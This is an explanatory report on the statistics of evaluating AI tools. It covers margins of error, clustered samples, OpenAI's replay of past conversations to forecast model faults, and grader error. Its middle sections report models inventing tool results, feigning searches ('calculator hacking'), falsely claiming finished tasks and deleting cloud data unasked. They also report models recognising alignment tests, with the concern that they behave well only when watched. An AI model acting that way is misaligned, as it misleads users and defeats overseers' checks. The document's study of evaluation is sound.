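| True success rate | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the margin of error takes up to four times as many cases, which is expensive if experts have to write the answers. Bowyer and colleagues cite a test of contract reading for which law students and attorneys labelled 510 documents at an estimated cost of $2 million. A test may be small because of a tight budget rather than carelessness, but the reason doesn't change its margin of error.

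A result often depends on far fewer cases than the advertised number. The insurance assistant's test had 1,000 questions, but its sensitivity of 80% is based on only the 50 that needed a human handler, so the confidence interval runs from 67% to 89%. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, the vendor would need 245 such questions. If one question in 20 needs a handler, it would have to collect about 4,900 questions to find that many.

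### Many cases from few customers

The table assumes independent cases, but vendors often take many cases from each of a few customers, and one customer's cases tend to be similar. If an insurer scans its policies badly, the assistant may fail all ten of that insurer's questions, and the last nine failures add little information to the first.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For $n$ cases in groups of $m$, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative is

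$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where the denominator is the design effect and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within one customer. A $\rho$ of 0 means that cases from the same customer are no more alike than cases from different ones. A $\rho$ of 1 means that each customer's cases all pass or all fail together.

Suppose the 200 cases came from 20 customers, ten from each, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 cases give about as much precision as 71 independent ones. The margin of error around 90% grows from about 4 points to about 7.

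Even the adjusted margin is slightly too narrow, because the testers must estimate the differences between customers from only 20 of them. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for standard corrections. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Anglin uses an additional correction for small numbers of groups, which widens the margin in this example to 7.4 points. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people who wrote about 30 texts each, intervals with that correction contained the true rate 94.7% of the time, so 20 customers can be enough for a reliable interval, though a wide one.

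Ignoring the groups altogether is a much more serious error. Anglin simulated tests with 5 to 50 people, about 30 texts from each and a correlation of about 0.11. The 95% confidence intervals that treated every text as independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time.

More cases from the same customers help only up to a point. If cases from the same customer have a correlation of 0.2, 20 customers can never be worth more than 100 independent cases, however many each contributes. Recruiting more customers is usually better. In one of Anglin's examples, 400 texts give a margin of 4.3 points if each person wrote ten of them and 9.3 points if each person wrote 50.

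Nobody outside the company can make this adjustment without knowing how many customers supplied the cases and how much their results varied. Guessing the correlation is risky because it differs greatly between tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, Miller (2024) calculated the effect of grouping for Anthropic's models on reading tests with several questions about each passage. The correct standard error (the figure multiplied by 1.96) was 1.1 times the naive one on one test and about three times the naive one on another, where 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

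Language models can answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the results removes some of that noise, but not the error from the chance selection of questions and customers for the test.

### The questions in the test and the questions outside it

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy needs a wider interval because the testers might have drawn different questions from that population. NIST analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks and notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population. A vendor that says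 its model suits customers' work is making a claim about generalised accuracy, so it should report the wider interval.

NIST's report also recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. This can give narrower intervals from the same data, but it requires more assumptions. It can also distinguish consistent errors from those that vary between runs. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about small tables and logic problems. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same logic problem varied more. A customer could reduce the errors that vary by running the AI model several times and comparing the answers, but this would help little with consistent errors.

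None of these intervals accounts for error from a badly chosen sampling frame. A vendor could draw 10,000 questions from its most enthusiastic customers and report a margin of error below one percentage point, but the result would describe only those customers.

### Comparing two versions

Testers can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same questions, because some questions are hard for any model and that difficulty cancels out. Miller recommends calculating the difference question by question. In the earlier example of a library of 5,000 prompts, a new version corrected 400 old failures and introduced 300 new ones, a net gain of 2 points. If the prompts are independent, the margin of error on that gain is about 1 point, so the improvement is probably real. If the company had tested the two versions on separate sets of 5,000 prompts, the margin would have been 1.5 points.

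With only 500 prompts and the same proportions, the margin on the paired comparison would be 3.3 points, and the company could not tell whether the new version was better or worse. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for calculating such intervals, notes that a gap of 2 points is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends power analysis, which calculates before a test how many cases are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Without it, a company may report that it found no regressions when its test was too small to detect the ones it was looking for.

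### What zero failures prove

For rare but serious errors, vendors often report that they saw none. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ independent successes in a row is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works well for about 30 cases or more.

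| Cases, all passed | Failure rate could be as high as | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost none |

Even a test of 300 cases with no failures does not rule out a failure rate near 1%, which would mean about 500 wrong answers a year for an insurer that handles 50,000 questions. If the vendor sees one failure, it needs about 470 cases rather than 300 to support the same 1% limit.

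*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether to release AI agents. It uses a score from ProofAgent.ai, a company that offers tools for testing agents. The score combines an agent's behaviour in tests with the quality of its instructions and evidence of compliance and oversight, but certain serious faults block release whatever the average. To check whether the score predicts failure, Bousetouane tested 12 configurations, made up of three models in two fields with either poor or full instructions and safeguards. Each configuration received its score from 25 test turns (single exchanges with the agent) and a pass or fail verdict from ten separate turns, on which four configurations passed.

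Separating the ten turns from the 25 was good practice, but ten turns are too few to establish that an agent is reliable. Even if a configuration made no mistakes on them, its failure rate on such turns could be as high as 26%. An agent that fails 10% of turns has a 35% chance of passing all ten. The uncertainty is larger if the turns belong to one conversation, because an early misunderstanding can affect every later turn. The paper's example command for a typical run uses only eight turns.

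Ten turns were enough to separate these configurations because they differed so much. In a larger run of 10,000 turns, the two stronger models with full instructions and safeguards failed on fewer than 1% of turns, while every other combination of model and instructions failed on about half or more. An agent that fails half the time has about one chance in 1,000 of completing ten turns without a failure. The paper reports that the score ranked failing configurations below passing ones with an AUROC of 0.98, which is good evidence that the score separates very bad agents from good ones. But a bank choosing between an agent that fails on 1% of turns and one that fails on 10% would need a much longer test.

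Bousetouane says the larger run's failure rates don't predict failures in service either, because its turns were designed to provoke mistakes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that a clean result on test cases isn't evidence about real use without an assumption that links the two. The paper compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the sets scored about 0.18 against each other and less than 0.06 against the real queries. Tests that imitate attackers can be expected to differ from most users' queries, and they may still resemble real attacks. But 300 clean results on them limit the failure rate only for prompts of that kind. To support a claim that the model fails on no more than 1% of policyholders' questions, the vendor would have to draw the 300 test cases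 at random from those questions.

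## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

A developer that stores its users' conversations can draw test cases at random from real use. OpenAI does this by taking users' conversations with its current model, having an unreleased model write the next reply, and counting how often that reply contains a fault. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also registered their forecasts for one model and later compared them with the model's behaviour after release, which developers rarely do in public.

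### How the method works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet.
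4. The researchers add any new fault to their list, fix the instructions that a grader will follow for each fault, and count. The rate among the replayed replies is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to check a train timetable online. The candidate model answers the same message, and a grader checks whether it falsely claims to have opened a page. If 20 of 100,000 replayed replies contain that fault, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

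Each replay covers a single reply, because the user's next message in the stored conversation was a response to the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the team's estimates.

### What the team forecast, and when

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All are with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The team used conversations with each version to forecast the behaviour of the next, producing three sets of forecasts.

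Each set covers 20 faults. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of misaligned behaviour, in which the model acts against its user's or developer's intentions, for example by inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task that it hasn't. One fault, "calculator hacking", first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

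The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore couldn't fit the new forecasts to the results, but the forecasts in the main analysis are not strictly pre-release. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in its inputs. Both corrections made its method look worse, which is some reason to trust the reporting.

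Williams and colleagues compare replay with two simpler methods. One uses the deliberately difficult prompts in OpenAI's existing safety tests. The other assumes that each fault will be as common in the new model as it was in the last one.

### Forecasting the direction of change

A developer first wants to know whether a fault will become more or less common. The difficult prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 changes on which to compare the two methods.

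| Change in the actual rate | Number of cases | Replay right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Replay did much better on large changes and no better on small ones. Its accuracy on large changes, 12 out of 13 (92%), became the study's best-known result, and the technology site The Decoder included it in its key points without saying that it applied only to large changes. The omission matters because nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so a developer can't tell whether a new forecast belongs to the group with 92% accuracy or the group with 57%.

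The 13 cases also come from all three releases, and only four are from GPT-5.4, the only release with registered forecasts. Replay predicted all four correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted two. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay is right in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 out of 10. The ties are still a weakness of the difficult prompts, because a test that every model passes can't predict an increase.

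### Forecasting the rates

The study measures the error in a forecast rate by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a median error of 1.5. If a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7. Across all 60 forecasts, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But faults that are common in one version are usually common in the next, so even a crude forecast would correlate well.

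The harder comparison is with the assumption that nothing changes. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how mixed the results were (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
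| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. That would have been a valuable warning, and assuming unchanged rates could not have provided it. But replay also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, when it tripled.

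For the formal comparison, the team scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If graders found a fault in $K$ of $N$ replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

and lower is better. Replay scored better than unchanged rates on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that a result at least this favourable to replay would turn up about 66% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The study therefore found no overall gain from replay over simply copying the last model's figures.

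It didn't show that the two methods are equally good, either. The score gives most weight to common faults, and the forecast for invented facts was bad enough on its own to turn a small average lead into a small deficit. Compared with the difficult prompts, replay scored better on six of nine faults (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation, because they had corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made before release, did not clearly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

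OpenAI's shorter account emphasises the 11 faults whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. For eight of them, replay came closer to the new rate than a forecast of no change. This selection favours replay because it includes only faults for which a forecast of no change was badly wrong. Among the nine faults that changed less, replay came closer for only three. Developers may still reasonably prefer replay, since they mainly want warning of large changes, but they should expect some false alarms and occasional serious misses.

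### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the live service. To separate the two, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. If $r(5.4\to5.2)$ is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ is the rate when it answers its own, and $r(5.4)$ is the rate in service, then

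$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the effect of the artificial environment. If one is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from the live service, and says it has since fixed this.

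This is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product with much the same users, so the result doesn't show that a sample of ChatGPT conversations would predict how the model behaves at an insurer, where the questions and documents are different. Even within ChatGPT, fault rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

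### Finding faults that nobody was looking for

Unlike a prompt library, replay can reveal faults that nobody at the company thought to test for, because the audit covers ordinary replies and isn't limited to one particular problem. When the team audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking and concluded that the audit would have caught the fault before release. However, the team already knew about the fault, and this is a single example involving a fairly common fault.

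For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and its audit of live conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects every fault that appears at least ten times in the sample. OpenAI estimates that the method, as used in these experiments, cannot detect faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

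Old conversations also can't include uses that only a new model makes possible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for very long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that existing pre-release tests had missed.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get a good score that doesn't predict its behaviour in service. Replay should reduce this problem because the messages come from real users. To check, the team showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for six sets of conventional tests. The conventional tests were often recognisable from their format, for instance when a question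 looked like one from an exam or asked for a file called solution.py.

The team also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment. They found them in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 27% of a set of tests for scheming (secretly working against its developers). This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 treated replayed chats as real, but weaker evidence about what it detected without writing it down.

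Replay hid the test from GPT-5.2, but a developer can't assume it will do so for every future model. In a later replay of coding tasks, in September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The comparison with the original records is rough because they came from several models. The news site Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be behaving well only to pass OpenAI's alignment tests. Against this, OpenAI reports that Astra still had about 57% fewer severe faults than Sol among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, and that reasoning about grading or monitoring in general was about equally common in replays and real use.

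### Replaying work that uses tools

Replay, like shadow testing, is harder when the model is an agent, because engineers can't let it act on live systems. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other systems hundreds of times in one task, and those systems will have changed since the original task.

To solve this, the team had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the coding agent Codex. The second model could consult the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated version of each task and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the second model worked without this extra material, and 49.5% of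 the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge mistook simulations for real about 42% of the time, so a newer judge could detect some difference. Even a convincing simulation can give the wrong fault rates. The team checked for this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, and found rates close to those in real internal use. This result is more useful than the judge's verdicts because it tests the quantity the developer wants to forecast. However, it applies only to OpenAI's programmers, on tasks for which the company could reconstruct the code. OpenAI treats these figures as a signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for customers.

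### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's private records can replay public conversations instead. The team tested this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older ChatGPT models and users who got free access and agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have less of a given fault, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

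Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors in these forecasts were far larger, by about 37 times on one measure, for six faults connected with agent-like work, such as misreporting tools or unfinished tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they offer few chances to observe such faults. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for one fault, the concealment of uncertainty.

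Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations about high-stakes misbehaviour, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The agreement may mean that ordinary chats reveal serious risks, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. A different judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

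A regulator or customer could therefore use public conversations to make rough comparisons between chat models. They couldn't check the resulting forecasts without the developer's help, because only the developer knows how often the faults occur in real use. For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study.

### What the forecasts leave out for customers

The main forecasts cover a narrow part of OpenAI's business. The team excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, which is the interface companies use to build their own tools on a model. It also excluded conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. An insurance assistant that runs through the API and reads scanned policies would be outside the sample both because it uses the API and because it works with attached files.

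The study also measures misbehaviour, not usefulness. Some of the faults matter a great deal to a paying customer, such as wrongly claiming to have completed a task, which GPT-5.4 did in about 259 of every 100,000 replies. But a model could avoid all 20 faults and still misread a flood exclusion. OpenAI says the technique could forecast any property of a model in use, which is plausible, but the study didn't test whether it can forecast success at customers' tasks.

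Finally, the rates include only what graders flagged, and OpenAI used its own GPT-5 Thinking to grade both the forecasts and the outcomes. If the graders missed half of all invented facts both times, the forecast could match the outcome perfectly while both were half the true rate.

### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI used replay in its safety documents before the study appeared in June 2026. In April it published replay estimates for GPT-5.5, but called the process "still experimental" and said its biases were sometimes significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, relies more on the method. It compares a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both largely cancel. It forecasts about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5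 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

The same document should have reported how the April forecasts for GPT-5.5 turned out. OpenAI says it couldn't check them fairly because it had changed the replay process too much since then, and promises to prioritise such checks. The changes may well have improved the method, but without that result readers can't tell how accurate it was. OpenAI could have avoided this by keeping a copy of the old process and running it once more after release.

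A forecast about coding was more accurate. The replay of internal tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. It released the model anyway, on the grounds that such actions remained rare, and advised users to supervise long coding tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks and found 34 such actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

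A vendor could apply the same standard to customers' tasks. Before release, the insurance assistant's vendor might register a forecast that between 3% and 5% of answers will be wrong, along with the grading method and the customers the forecast covers. Three months later, it would grade a random sample of real answers in the same way and publish the result, alongside the error rate it would have forecast by assuming no change from the previous version. Since everyone could see if the forecast was wrong, the vendor would have a reason to test carefully. The result would come too late for the first customers' decisions, but they could ask how accurate the vendor's earlier forecasts were.

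## Whether a high score shows that the tool does its job

A vendor can test a tool on plenty of well-chosen cases and still measure something other than what its customers need. Police in Roseville, California, had this problem with Flock Safety's cameras. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads each licence plate and alerts the police if it matches a list of plates from stolen cars and cars linked to serious crimes. The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that 1,011 of them (71%) came from misread plates, although Flock advertised accuracy above 90%.

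### How an accurate camera can send mostly false alerts

Flock's figures and the police figure measure different things. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026) reports Flock's claim that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. If the errors were independent, software that read 96% of characters correctly would read about 75% of seven-character plates perfectly, since 0.96 to the seventh power is 0.75. The real share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster on dirty or distant plates. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) reports that Flock has also claimed to capture 93 of every 100 plates accurately. The institute represents residents who are suing two cities over such cameras.

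The police counted 416 correct alerts, which was 29% of all alerts (the positive predictive value). Even accurate cameras can have a low positive predictive value, because wanted cars are rare. Suppose the cameras read a million plates, of which 100 belong to wanted cars, and misread 4% of them. If one in 200 of the 40,000 misread plates happens to match a plate on the hotlist, the police get about 200 false alerts and 96 true ones. About 68% of the alerts are false, although the cameras read 96% of whole plates correctly.

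In general,

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{w(1-m)}{w(1-m)+(1-w)\,m\,c}$$

where $w$ is the share of passing cars that are wanted, $m$ is the share of plates misread, and $c$ is the chance that a misread plate matches the hotlist. A police force that adds plates from distant regions to its hotlist raises $c$ without putting many more wanted cars on its own streets, so a larger share of its alerts will be false. To make 90% of alerts correct in the original example, the cameras would have to misread only about 0.2% of plates.

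The figures of 96% accuracy and 71% inaccuracy could both describe the same camera on the same day, so they can't show that performance fell once the cameras left the test site. It may have fallen, and Forrester's *Rules Of The Road*, a post by a research and advisory firm, treats the "gap" between the figures as a sign that it did. The two figures also don't show that Flock's figure is right, and Flock has not published its test method or sample size, according to Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by a public relations consultancy.

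### The dispute over Roseville's cameras

Flock blamed the errors partly on a "particularly unique deployment". Roseville had asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of cars, to avoid recording faces. Flock said the city also had older hardware, and that the cameras were higher and farther from traffic than the company usually recommends. If so, Roseville's results are weak evidence about cities with standard installations.

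Flock added that the cameras' performance had since improved significantly. The police disputed this, though Techdirt doesn't report that they disputed the hardware explanation. In April 2025, a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong, according to Red Banyan. One week is a small sample, but that error rate is hard to reconcile with a large improvement.

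The city says no misread led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hotlist and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. An officer must then see the physical plate before stopping anyone. The 1,011 misreads came to about 1.4 a day, which dispatchers can probably handle. Some were repeats. TechSpot reports that the cameras misread one driver's plate at least six times, each time taking a 9 for an 8. The police still use the system and say it has helped them solve crimes. They also point out that the 71% applies only to automatic alerts, while officers mostly use the cameras to search for particular vehicles.

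A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't prove that the cameras were useless to Roseville. The alerts also can't be used to calculate the system's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many wanted cars passed without triggering one. Carscoops (2026), a car news site, describes emails in which supervisors complained of repeated missed reads. Missed reads may matter more than false alarms to a police force looking for stolen cars.

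Even if a camera read every plate correctly, some alerts would be wrong. 404 Media reports on an audit of Los Angeles police, whose cameras read plates more than 210 million times in two months of 2025. In 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the plate matched the hotlist, but the car turned out not to be stolen. Red Banyan puts the total at 498 alerts and says that the main cause was out-of-date lists. Flock Safety itself advises buyers to ask much more than "Can it read plates?"

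### Whether a test measures what its name says

Researchers call this property construct validity. Flock's character count may be a valid measure of reading, but it is a poor measure of how well the tool finds stolen cars. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. About 41% used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of people in an invented conversation. Just over half of the benchmark papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

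A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. It uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger ones. Conversely, 21% of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format. A model that gives the right answer but misplaces a bracket may fail such a test, even though a customer might never notice the mistake.

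These are researchers' benchmarks, and a vendor's private test may be better or worse. A customer can learn a lot about a test by reading 20 of its questions. If a test called "claims handling" consists of multiple-choice questions about policy wording, an insurer's staff will see that it leaves out most of their work. Even a test made of real claims measures only the quality of answers, so the insurer needs a trial that measures outcomes to find out whether policyholders are better off.

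### How graders make mistakes

Even a well-designed test can give misleading scores if the answers are graded badly. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a stored one. Another model graded at least some answers in 17% of benchmarks, and people did so in 13%.

Grading programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they recognise only what the programmer anticipated. A program that searches for "30 May" will reject the correct answer "May 30th" and accept "you don't need to file by 30 May", which could lead the policyholder to lose the claim.

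People can recognise a good answer that nobody expected, but they disagree. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which code enters an open-source project, to review 47 changes written by human programmers without being told who wrote them. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the reviewers accepted only about 68%. The setting may explain some of the difference, because the changes were old and the reviewers lacked their usual automatic checks. Experts can also disagree about what the correct answer is, as a vendor and outside researchers did over which patients had sepsis.

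Models can grade free-text answers at a fraction of the cost of experts. But their mistakes tend to be consistent, so grading the same answers again may just repeat them. A model may also favour answers from its own family of models, a risk that Sheahan and Carroll acknowledged when they used GPT-5.4 as a judge. Models may be worse than people at noticing what is missing. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited a programming benchmark. In 9.4% of tasks, human engineers most often blamed tests that let incomplete work pass. A review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision blamed such tests in only 4.1%.

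To check a grader, a vendor can have experts grade a sample of the same answers. The share on which they agree sounds like the obvious measure, but it can hide a useless grader. Suppose an expert and a model each grade 100 of the insurance assistant's answers:

| | Expert says correct | Expert says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says correct | 84 | 6 |
| Model says wrong | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 answers, yet the model accepted six of the ten wrong ones. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would occur by chance:

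$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.88, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each had assigned the same number of passes at random, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 0.33, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The vendor should also report how well two experts agree. In Bean and colleagues' review, pairs of specialists in the field independently classified 46 of the papers. Their average kappa was 0.52, using a version that treats chance as guessing evenly among the options. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to 76% agreement. If experts agree no better than this on insurance answers, the vendor probably needs to clarify its grading rules before trying to improve the grader.

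### How grader error changes the success rate

Suppose a grader accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. If the true success rate is $p$, the reported rate will on average be

$$q=pa+(1-p)b$$

With $a$ at 95% and $b$ at 30%, an assistant that is right 80% of the time will score 82%, which is only two points too high. But one that is right half the time will score 62.5%, and a perfect one 95%. The grader scores weak models too high and strong ones too low. It also shrinks the difference between any two models to 65% of its real size, since $a-b$ is 0.65. If the grader is more lenient with one model than with another, it can even reverse their ranking.

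More test questions don't help, because the bias stays the same however many answers the grader marks. The vendor can correct for it by rearranging the formula:

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

This requires good estimates of $a$ and $b$, but the wrong answers needed to estimate $b$ are often scarce. If experts regrade 100 answers and find 20 wrong, and the grader had accepted six of those 20, the estimate of $b$ is 30%, but the true value could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. A reported score of 82% is then compatible with a true success rate from about 70% to 84%, even if the vendor tested 10,000 questions and knew $a$ exactly.

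### Programming tests that reject correct work

Programming should be easy to grade, because a computer can run the code. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI programmers, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. The model passes if the fix passes tests that the model never sees. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and remove the unfair ones.

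In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that didn't matter. For example, one test called a new function using `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

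OpenAI audited only the problems where bad tests were most likely, so the 59.4% amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. That is still a lot when the best models were scoring about 81% and most of the remaining failures were on hard or faulty problems. Some models had also seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description, and on one of them its reasoning included a detail from a later version of the software. Scores could therefore rise because models have memorized more of the benchmark.

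OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. It later audited that one too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

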